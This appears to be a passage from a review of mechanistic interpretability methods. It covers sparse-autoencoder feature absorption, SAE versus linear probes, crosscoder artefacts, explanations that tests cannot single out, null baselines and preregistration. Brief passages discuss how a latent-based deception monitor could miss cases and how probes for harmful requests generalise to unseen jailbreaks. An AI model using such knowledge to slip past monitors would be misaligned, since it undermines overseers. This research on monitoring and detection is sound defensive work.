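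In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an effect they call feature absorption, which they first produced in a simulation with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the first latent stopped firing if both were present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

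One study examined how Gemma-2-2B names the first letter of a word. In a published autoencoder for layer 3, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S", but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", fires instead. Its direction has about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to a probe for the letter S, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal.

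Ablating latent 1085 on "short" affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. When the team first removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. So the model does use a first-letter feature, but the autoencoder has split it between latents, and a reader could not tell this from latent 6510's top examples.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent dominates. A safety monitor that relied on one latent to detect deception could miss cases for the same reason.

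### Dictionaries of different sizes

Bricken's team noticed that one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. If enlarging a dictionary only split broad latents into narrower ones, dictionaries of different sizes would represent the same information at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A drop in reconstruction error means that the added latent supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked, and a rise means that the smaller dictionary already covered that information.

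"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 small. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had no close match in the smaller one, including a latent for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its reconstruction error, which means the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The L1 penalty favours the larger dictionary for the same reason it favours absorption, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

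Leask and colleagues looked for merged features by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

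This doesn't prove that the model builds "Einstein" from those parts. The second autoencoder also has a sparsity objective, so the same doubt applies to its output. It explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The comparison of sizes is stronger evidence against the 2023 conjecture. None of the dictionaries looked like a final list, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size to suit the task. But they studied only two models, and no dictionaries as large as Templeton's.

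### Simple probes as competitors

A dictionary that misses the true features could still be useful. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe trained on a few of them should need less data than one trained on the whole activation and be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents improve classification, using 113 yes-or-no datasets and mainly Gemma-2-9B. They simulated a practitioner who tries several ordinary methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, then added latent-based probes to the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the probes didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced either. In direct comparisons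 with logistic regression, latent-based probes showed no advantage when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it never fired on the French phrase. Its description should have specified the language.

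In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that latent-based probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. They used each latent's highest activation across the whole text. When Kantamneni's team did the same, the share of datasets on which latent-based probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes also used the whole text, that share fell to 8.7%, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more tokens.

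The team similarly corrected one of its own findings, which had looked like a success for autoencoders. One latent had identified sentences that a well-known grammar dataset wrongly labelled as correct, but logistic regression identified such errors too.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar failures in 2025 on a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on requests that used some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and tested them on requests that used others. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could fit the training data, and although about 20 latents together could, they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

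An ordinary probe also did worse when the team trained it on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. It may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, or the model may represent harmful intent as many concepts, which the ordinary probe combines. The team could not tell which explanation was right, but it reduced its work on autoencoders, citing this result and other groups' failures with them in probing, steering and removing knowledge.

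### Latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model

Chat models begin as base models, which developers then tune on conversations. To find out what this tuning changes, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both models on the same text. Each latent has one activation, f, but two decoder vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activations. The vectors can have any length, and the lengths are supposed to show which model uses the latent:

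Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

A value of 0.5 means the two vectors are equally long. A value of 1 means the base model's vector has zero length, which researchers took as a sign that chat tuning had introduced the concept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They found 3,176 "chat-only" latents, with Δ of at least 0.9, but suspected that the L1 penalty had made some of them look chat-only. A crosscoder's penalty on each latent is proportional to f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), which can make a concept shared by both models look new in the chat model.

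Complete shrinkage affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and let c be the amount that the latent rebuilds in the base model. The base model's part of the loss is then

(0.3 − c)² + λc,

which is lowest at c = 0.3 − λ/2. If λ is 0.6, the best value of c is zero. The same calculation for the chat model gives 0.7, so Δ is 1 and the concept appears to be absent from the base model.

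In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models. A single shared latent has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together each have a penalty of 1, which also totals 2. The L1 penalty therefore gives no reason to prefer the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with vectors pointing in the same direction.

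BatchTopK removes the cause of both problems. It does not penalize length, so the base vector in the first example can keep its length of 0.3, and Δ becomes 0.85, below the chat-only range. It also limits how many latents can be active, and a shared latent counts as one latent toward that limit instead of the two in a separate pair.

To check the latents themselves, the team measured how well each one's chat vector explained the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. This ratio is near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. The team calculated it separately for the part of the activations the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct, where shrinkage would leave the concept, and the part it had reconstructed, where decoupling would put it. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed this check, while most of the BatchTopK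 crosscoder's passed. The L1 crosscoder found fewer genuine chat-only latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder, even though it had labeled more latents as chat-only.

An intervention supported the same conclusion. The team added the chat vectors of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's. They used nine tokens near the start of each response, where the two models differ most. Under BatchTopK, the half of the selected latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. Under L1, the half with the highest Δ did no better than the rest. When the team ranked the L1 latents by the ratios instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had captured real differences between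 the models, but ranking by Δ did not separate them from the artefacts.

Many of the BatchTopK latents are easy to interpret. Some respond to harmful requests or to false statements by the user. One responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" About 40% of the latents fire mainly on the tokens that mark the start or end of a conversation turn.

The claim that chat tuning produces chat-specific latents therefore survives for a better-chosen set of latents, but a vanished base-model vector in a crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty is no longer evidence for it. Even a latent in the better-chosen set may not represent a new concept, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for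 at least as much of the chat behaviour as the latents did. BatchTopK also recovered features poorly in Korznikov's artificial data, so it does not fix autoencoders in general.

### What supporters now claim

Sam Marks, who had worked on using latents to find circuits, objected to how DeepMind's team interpreted its probing results. Marks argued that even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts, a probe limited to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a test of whether the latents are real. DeepMind's team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, that such a large gap between the probes still counts against autoencoders, and that several failures had led it to change its priorities.

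A reader of DeepMind's post argued that the labels in such tests follow a human idea of harm, which may differ slightly from the model's own concept. A latent could capture the model's concept correctly and still score worse than a probe trained on human labels. The reader suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, which would test more directly whether latents match the units the model uses.

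Marks sees more promise in problems where nobody has data that separates a wanted cue from an unwanted one. In one experiment, a classifier predicted people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. A person could use descriptions of the relevant latents to find and remove the ones about gender, without any examples that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the experiment less impressive, but still argues that the approach could work where no such shortcut exists.

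The most common defence is that latents help researchers form hypotheses. Smith and colleagues used latents to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets, and corrected the data before running the main comparison. They still recommend autoencoders for investigating puzzling behaviour. In the discussion with Marks, one participant compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which can reveal useful groups without showing that the groups are fundamental. Marks agreed, and said that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts probably had "a big update to make".

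By November 2026, the survey by Barez and colleagues listed absorption, splitting, duplicate latents and instability between training runs as separate failure modes. The conjecture that a large enough dictionary would reveal the true features now has little support. Latents are still useful for suggesting hypotheses, though ordinary probes can sometimes do that too. Kantamneni's team used a latent to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. They then found that logistic regression pointed to the same flaw.

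## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation, 2025–2026

In most disputes so far, two or more explanations fit the published evidence until someone found a test that separated them. Researchers usually treated this ambiguity as a flaw in a particular study. Since 2025, some have argued that the problem is general, because the field's accepted tests can't single out one explanation even when researchers run them perfectly.

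Statisticians call the missing property identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it would produce different data. Someone who sees only the total of two numbers can't tell 3 and 4 from 2 and 5, no matter how many times they see it. Likewise, a mechanistic explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. If hundreds of incompatible explanations pass, passing is weak evidence for any of them.

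### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit the same network. They trained networks on logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate circuit. In a network that computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with about 536 interpretations each. They also tried the opposite strategy, starting from an algorithm and looking for a matching place in the network, and found 159 mappings.

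XOR has more than one formula. It can be "A or B, but not both", or it can be "A without B, or B without A". A four-neuron network, simpler than the one Méloux's team searched, can contain both. Let it answer "true" when

score = n₁ − 2n₂ + n₃ + n₄

is above 0.5.

| A, B | n₁ = ReLU(A+B) | n₂ = ReLU(A+B−1) | n₃ = ReLU(A−B) | n₄ = ReLU(B−A) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
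| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons n₁ and n₂ still produce the correct output for all four inputs when n₃ and n₄ are set to zero, using the first formula, and n₃ and n₄ do the same with the second formula when n₁ and n₂ are set to zero instead. Six of the 16 possible subsets of neurons are perfect circuits.

One circuit can also have several interpretations, because a neuron outputs a number and the researcher has to decide which numbers count as "true". Neuron n₁ outputs 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if the cut-off is 0.5 and "A and B" if it is 1.5. When all four neurons are in the circuit, both interpretations fit the output because n₃ and n₄ already determine it.

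Counting every circuit overstates the variety, because four of the six circuits here each consist of one of the two pairs plus extra neurons. But Méloux and colleagues still found many incompatible circuits when they kept only the smallest ones. The number grew steeply with network size and fell when they trained one network on several functions at once. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits in a network trained on images of handwritten digits.

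### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the task. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

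*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), largely by Méloux's team, argues that interpretability has the same weakness. It collects cases in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It also cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods based on causal abstraction can produce such explanations too, at least when researchers may map an algorithm onto the network in any way they choose.

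Some of these cases are more damaging than others. A random network still computes some function of its input, so a circuit that reproduces that function may describe it correctly. The more damaging cases are explanations that attribute to the network something it has had no chance to learn, such as how to recognize the sentiment of a film review.

The remedy is a version of the null baseline. The researcher runs the whole method on many randomised copies of the network and calculates

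p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies).

If none of 100 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven match, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews comfortably beat guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly beat probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that "terrible" marks a bad review. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the locations of places beat the random copies in the final layers. In that test, the random copies kept the trained word representations, which alone explained about 45% of the variation, so the test measured only what the later layers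 added.

Beating random weights is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges. The test also can't distinguish between the two XOR circuits, because both reproduce the trained network perfectly and so get the same p-value.

### An explanation as an estimate

The larger proposal in *The Dead Salmons* is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher declares three things in advance: the questions the explanation should answer about the network, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error,

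L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them.

All six circuits have zero error if they only have to match the XOR network's output on each input. Some fail when they must also predict what happens after a neuron is removed. If n₁ and n₂ were the whole mechanism, removing n₁ would break the network, but it still answers every input correctly. If n₃ and n₄ were the whole mechanism, removing n₂ would have no effect, but the network then gets (1, 1) wrong. The full set of four neurons correctly predicts both results.

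An appendix proves the general point with an even smaller network, in which two neurons copy the same input and the output is true if either neuron is. The two one-neuron circuits are symmetric, so no preference for smaller or simpler circuits can decide between them. Forcing one neuron to 1 while the input is 0 shows that both neurons matter. Adding tests can never enlarge the set of perfect explanations. This is the best argument for interventions where rival explanations predict different results, although in these examples one knows in advance which neurons to change, while in a language model finding those interventions is most of the work.

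The framework doesn't stop a researcher from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation. It only makes the choice visible.

### What the usual scores leave untested

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, compare interpretability with econometrics, where a paper that claims a cause normally states the assumptions under which its data would reveal one. They argue that interpretability papers tend to report a good score instead, and they give examples from four common methods.

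| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption left untested | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The circuit includes every route to the output, and the patch opens no new one | The effect travels along a dormant or parallel route |
| Steering with a latent | Activating the latent changes behaviour | The dictionary matches the model's own features, and they don't divide further | A latent can have an effect without being a basic unit |
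| Causal abstraction | The network and the algorithm agree after swaps | The search found a real correspondence | The optimiser found a spurious one |
| Probing with ablation | Ablation does or doesn't change behaviour | The concept sits in one small place, and ablation removed all of it | The concept is spread out, so ablation seems to do nothing |

The disputes already described include an example of every row. In Makelov's two-coordinate layer, for example, a patch opens a route that the network doesn't normally use.

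Lin and Liu audited ten papers, deliberately chosen to cover several methods, to find out how often papers state such assumptions. None had a section devoted to the assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five offered a score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three did so with caveats. The other two, one of them by Makelov's team, were studies of how methods fail.

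One person coded all the entries in the audit, and at least one looks wrong. The audit records no falsification test or sensitivity analysis in the original study of the indirect-object circuit. But Wang's team directly tested the completeness assumption in the table's first row. They searched for sets of heads that would expose missing parts of their circuit, and reported finding some.

In a larger audit of 30 papers by two coders, again no paper had a section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements. However, the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. An abstract can't contain a section on assumptions, so the count of zero was almost guaranteed. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26) and only moderately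 on substitution (0.43). When another coder repeated the work, their disclosure labels matched the settled ones barely more than chance would predict (0.08).

Lin and Liu accept that the exact counts are unreliable and that neither sample measures how common the practice is. The table, which doesn't depend on the counts, is the more useful part of the paper.

### Whether different explanations can be equivalent

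Multiple explanations may be harmless if they are equivalent at a higher level. Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this with their 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence. Even when they kept word frequencies the same and only drew fresh examples, the search returned different circuits that worked equally well. Activations from runs on rare words could also substitute for those from runs on common words. In a smaller test on subject–verb agreement, they again found different circuits with much the same function. Their tests could have missed advantages of up to about one or two percentage points, and they didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

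In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations give the same explanation if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this equivalence without knowing either interpretation, they make variants of each network that should work in the same way, by altering parts outside its circuit, and then compare activations. The equivalence score is 0 if a network always resembles its own variants more than it resembles the other network, and 1 if this is true only half the time.

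One test compared networks that use six hand-written algorithms to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. Networks that sorted the list in different ways averaged 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with networks that counted duplicates. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 across the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits, but the families also differ in training and design, which could by itself lower the similarity.

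Sun and Toneva's definition works only after someone chooses a level of detail, and at a coarse enough level almost any two explanations are equivalent. At the level of "computes XOR", the two pairs of neurons count as one explanation, even though they imply different results from deleting n₂. Having several explanations is therefore harmless when they all imply the same answer to the question being asked, but they may imply different answers about how to disable a behaviour.

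### Variables that the researcher chooses

Another response is that nobody should expect a single answer, because researchers partly decide what the variables are. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask whether obesity causes death, which has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change. "Truthfulness" in a language model is at least as vague. There is no formula for determining whether a given direction should be called "truthfulness", so researchers have to judge from examples.

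Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite position in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If they are right, an explanation's fidelity to the network is objective. *The Dead Salmons* replies that even someone who believes in one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. It also holds that people may choose their questions freely, but that the network then determines how well each explanation answers them.

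The Othello dispute supports this compromise. Colour and ownership are both legitimate labels for a disc, but a linear probe could read only ownership from the network's activations.

### Whether toy networks exaggerate

The counts from XOR may not carry over much to language models, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. A network with a trivial task has plenty of spare capacity for redundant solutions. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* supports this objection with experiments on small networks, where simpler tasks led to more redundant circuits. But larger hidden layers also led to significantly more equivalent circuits, and language models are far larger. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

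Direct evidence from language models is more informative. The thousands of analyses of the indirect-object task had already produced conflicting circuits, though partly because their sizes differed. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for alternatives of similar size. After finding one circuit in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Each picks the right name 100% of the time when every other connection is set to zero. The team then found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections shared by all of them kept shrinking as more were found.

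Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms operate side by side in the normal model, but their own figures fit that poorly. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2%, although the remaining network still contained 93% of the second circuit's connections. Some drop was to be expected, because the search had favoured circuits whose removal does damage. But if the second circuit were an independent mechanism in the intact model, it should have kept working unless the 96 connections it shares with the first were crucial to it. It may instead work only when the rest of the network is switched off, which never happens in ordinary use.

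The experiment therefore shows that in GPT-2, as in a toy network, a perfect score under zero ablation doesn't single out one circuit. It doesn't show how many mechanisms GPT-2 uses for the task.

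## Norms for naming and testing the closest rival

Even when many explanations get a perfect score, researchers can try to rule out the one most like their own. In most disputes so far, the rival explanation that prevailed could be stated in a sentence, but it came from another team, sometimes years later. With better research habits, researchers might have found it sooner.

### Chamberlin and Platt

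In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin compared a scientist's feeling for a theory to a parent's affection for a child. Someone with a single explanation unconsciously looks for facts that fit it and neglects those that don't. He proposed developing every reasonable explanation side by side, so that none becomes the favourite.

Rival hypotheses may all be partly right. Geologists disagreed about whether the basins of the Great Lakes began as river valleys, as hollows dug by glaciers or as places where the earth's crust had sunk. Chamberlin thought all three had contributed, and that the real question was how much each had. Similarly, induction heads and function-vector heads both matter for few-shot learning in small models.

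*Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) turned the idea into a routine in which a scientist lists alternative hypotheses, runs an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, and repeats the process with whatever remains. One of Platt's examples is benzene. There should be five compounds with two of the hydrogen atoms replaced if benzene's bonds alternate between two kinds, but only three if the bonds are all alike. Chemists found three, which excluded the alternating bonds.

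Platt distrusted numerical agreement that doesn't rule out any rival theory. Bohr's and Schrödinger's theories of the atom predict the same value for one physical constant, so even a perfect match with the measured value can't decide between them. Similarly, if two proposed circuits both reproduce a model's answers 100% of the time, that agreement can't show which one is right.

Platt credited this routine with the rapid progress of molecular biology, but supported the claim with examples rather than a systematic comparison. The routine remains uncommon despite decades of praise in textbooks. *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?* reports that in a random sample of 100 studies, 21 tested two hypotheses and 8 tested more. Advice alone seems to change little, so a useful norm should produce something a reviewer can check.

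The routine also works best when the list of hypotheses is short. Platt quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought there were "only about 5 different ways" that cells could synthesise proteins. The small XOR network that Méloux's team searched had 85 perfect circuits, with hundreds of interpretations each. Nobody can test that many rivals, so it makes sense to concentrate on the closest one.

### A four-step procedure

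For a mechanistic claim, the routine could look like this:

1. State the claim, including the quantity, where the network carries it, how later parts use it, and on which inputs.
2. Write down the closest rival, which is the account that fits all the existing evidence and differs least from the claim.
3. Find an input or an intervention for which the two predict different results. If there isn't one, report both accounts.
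4. Choose the measure and the threshold, including the result that would count against the claim, and only then run the test.

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) followed most of these steps with a small language model that learned a rule and then lost it. By step 925 of training, the model continued "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he" in 94% of test cases. By step 3,500 it almost never did, although the training data still contained evidence for the rule. The two hypotheses were erasure, in which the model had lost the whole construction, and displacement, in which a stronger habit of writing "he" had overridden the rule.

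The team tested erasure against displacement with prompts like "Tom cried because", where the rule and the habit agree. Only erasure predicts mistakes on these prompts. The model made none, which rules out erasure as the team had defined it.

A closer rival, however, is that the model has stopped using the name's gender and now writes "he" by default. That would also produce the observed scores, near zero for Sue and perfect for Tom. A better test would compare the model's preference for "she" after the two names. If the rule survives but is too weak, that preference should still be higher after "Sue", whereas if the model no longer uses the name's gender, it should be about equal after both. One of the team's later measurements favours the closer rival, because a probe's ability to recover the name's gender at the point of prediction fell towards chance. The second step is the hardest of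 the four, and even a careful team can stop at a rival that is too easy to rule out.

### Null baselines and matched controls

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, list missing null baselines among common pitfalls. They recommend running the method on random models or scrambled labels and checking that the results get worse. For a probe, this requires little more than training a second probe, but for a sparse autoencoder on a large model, it means training a second dictionary.

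This norm has the best record of any discussed here. By following it, researchers found saliency maps that barely depended on the network and average interpretability scores that barely depended on training. It has also helped catch errors within a single study. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes to find answers that a simpler method had missed in a model's activations. When the task was to name an object's colour, some probes had the right answer among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time. A control task showed that these probes were relying on how common each colour was, and Nadaf threw out six results.

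A null baseline can pass at one scale and fail at another, as it did for autoencoder interpretability scores. Researchers should repeat the baseline whenever they extend a claim to larger models.

Ablation studies need controls matched for activity, as the work on knowledge neurons showed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) is a good example. For each combination of task and architecture, it ablated the latents that seemed important for the task and ran 20 control ablations, each removing the same number of other latents that activated with similar frequency and strength. Ablating the chosen latents lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations, and by more than the controls did.

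Matching on activity does not protect against a second mechanism that overlaps with the first. Yin and Steinhardt could separate induction heads from function-vector heads only because they knew about both. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) raise a related problem in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*: activation patching assigns effects to individual components and can hide effects that depend on several components together.

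A matched control also does not show that a circuit is general. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected attention heads by the patterns they respond to, ablated them, and compared the damage with that from ablating matched random heads. The method worked across three models of about a billion parameters, but it identified different circuits in each.

### Running the test where the claim is false

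A null baseline usually removes everything a network has learned. A stricter control keeps a working network and removes only the claimed mechanism. The reason for doing so is a simple ratio:

weight of a result = P(result | claim) / P(result | rival).

If a result is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence for the claim. The ratio was close to 1 for Stander's interventions on permutation networks, because the interventions had the same kinds of effect in networks with no useful cosets to detect.

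This control takes little work when a suitable network already exists. In language models, researchers may have to build the false case, as Farquhar's team did by inserting the words "Banana" and "Shed" at random. They can also damage a network deliberately, as McCann (2026) did in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*. McCann explained a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets, then made a decoy by averaging some of the transformer's output weights so that the decoy confused neighbouring depths. The mismatch between explanation and network was 0.00023 for the real network and 0.226 for the decoy.

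The decoy shows that McCann's measure can detect a serious fault. But the decoy gives wrong answers, so any test of behaviour would also have caught it. A decoy that gave the right answers by another method would be closer to the cases that have caused trouble.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reviews its record in psychology. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original published studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration reduces selective reporting. Researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways, so the comparison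 isn't conclusive.

Vaccaro is concerned with behavioural experiments on AI systems, which involve many defensible choices and are very easy to rerun. Most interpretability experiments share both properties.

A few studies in 2026 registered their predictions and reported which ones failed. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied language models that write one wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. *LawKAN* (2026) is about network design rather than interpretability, but it has an unusually long list of predictions.

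| Study | Predictions | Passed | Failed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 29 | 23 | 6 | – |
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 | 22 | 12 | 8 that the team could not score |
| *LawKAN* | 130 | 83 | 29 | 14 in the right direction but below the threshold, 4 without a clear test |

Between 21% and 29% of the predictions failed. If that failure rate is roughly typical, papers that report only successes are probably leaving some results out. The *LawKAN* figures deserve less weight because the predictions were in an internal log, so outsiders cannot check the dates.

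Li and Sreedhar predicted which rules would survive in training data from the web by ranking how often the evidence for each one appeared. Both ranking predictions failed. For each of seven groups of predictions, they had also written down a result that would count as a serious failure, and two of these occurred. In one, adding evidence for the lost rule never restored it. They also fixed their criteria for discarding invalid runs beforehand, and applied them even to a result that would otherwise have counted as a success.

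Nadaf reported a more complete reversal. Nadaf hypothesised that a function vector would fail to steer a model wherever the right answer could not be decoded with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to earlier activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the answer could not be decoded. Nadaf had expected the opposite pattern, in which the answer could be decoded but steering failed, to be common, but it appeared in only three. Nadaf also predicted that steering would make a model capitalise a word at most 5% of the time, but in the Llama and Gemma models it succeeded 41% to 87% of the time.

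Registering a test doesn't guarantee that it measures what its name suggests. Agarwal and colleagues located the layers where the wrong sign gains its lead and subtracted a "minus" direction there. In Phi-4, 97% to 100% of the errors traced to the last quarter of the layers, more than in any other model, yet the intervention flipped only about 4% of the wrong minus signs. The team had predicted that Phi-4 would resist the intervention. A random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 signs across all the models. These results are solid, but Phi-4 writes the sign across about 15 layers, so a close rival explanation is that its mechanism is late but not localised in any useful sense.

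The team's explanation for the differences between models is weaker than the registered results. The team proposes that layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen are harder to steer than layers that always push towards minus. Llama-3.3-70B is a counterexample. The team classes it as a pure amplifier, yet it was the most steerable model on calculus problems, where the intervention flipped 13 of its 14 held-out errors.

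A threshold is also useless if the claim is certain to meet it. McCann set four thresholds before analysing the bracket network. Three were certain to be met because the explanation was a rewritten copy of the network, as McCann acknowledges. The fourth was a real test, and the network missed it by a factor of 1.74. When McCann used the same explanation to predict the effects of ablations in four retrained networks, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, below the required 0.99.

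Holding data back is the main burden. Agarwal and colleagues reserved 2,253 of their 3,253 cases for the final tests, and it took 4,050 problems to get enough errors from one model.

### Reporting across defensible settings

Even a registered analysis uses only one of many possible sets of choices. Mahale's thousands of analyses of the indirect-object task showed how much these choices can matter for circuits. Vaccaro ran a similar exercise on anchoring, people's tendency to move their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

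Researchers usually defend a result by showing that it holds in several models. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could choose three models from different families after seeing the results and truthfully report "consistent evidence" of anchoring in all of them. Researchers therefore need to fix a separate list of settings for a robustness check before running it.

The runs can take a lot of computing time, but a small grid of two ablation methods, two metrics and two sets of prompts needs only eight. Researchers should also report the results separately, because zero ablation and resampling delete different information. If a circuit passes one test and fails the other, both results may be correct, and an average would hide that. This norm reveals fragile claims but doesn't show which setting is right.

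### Review by outsiders

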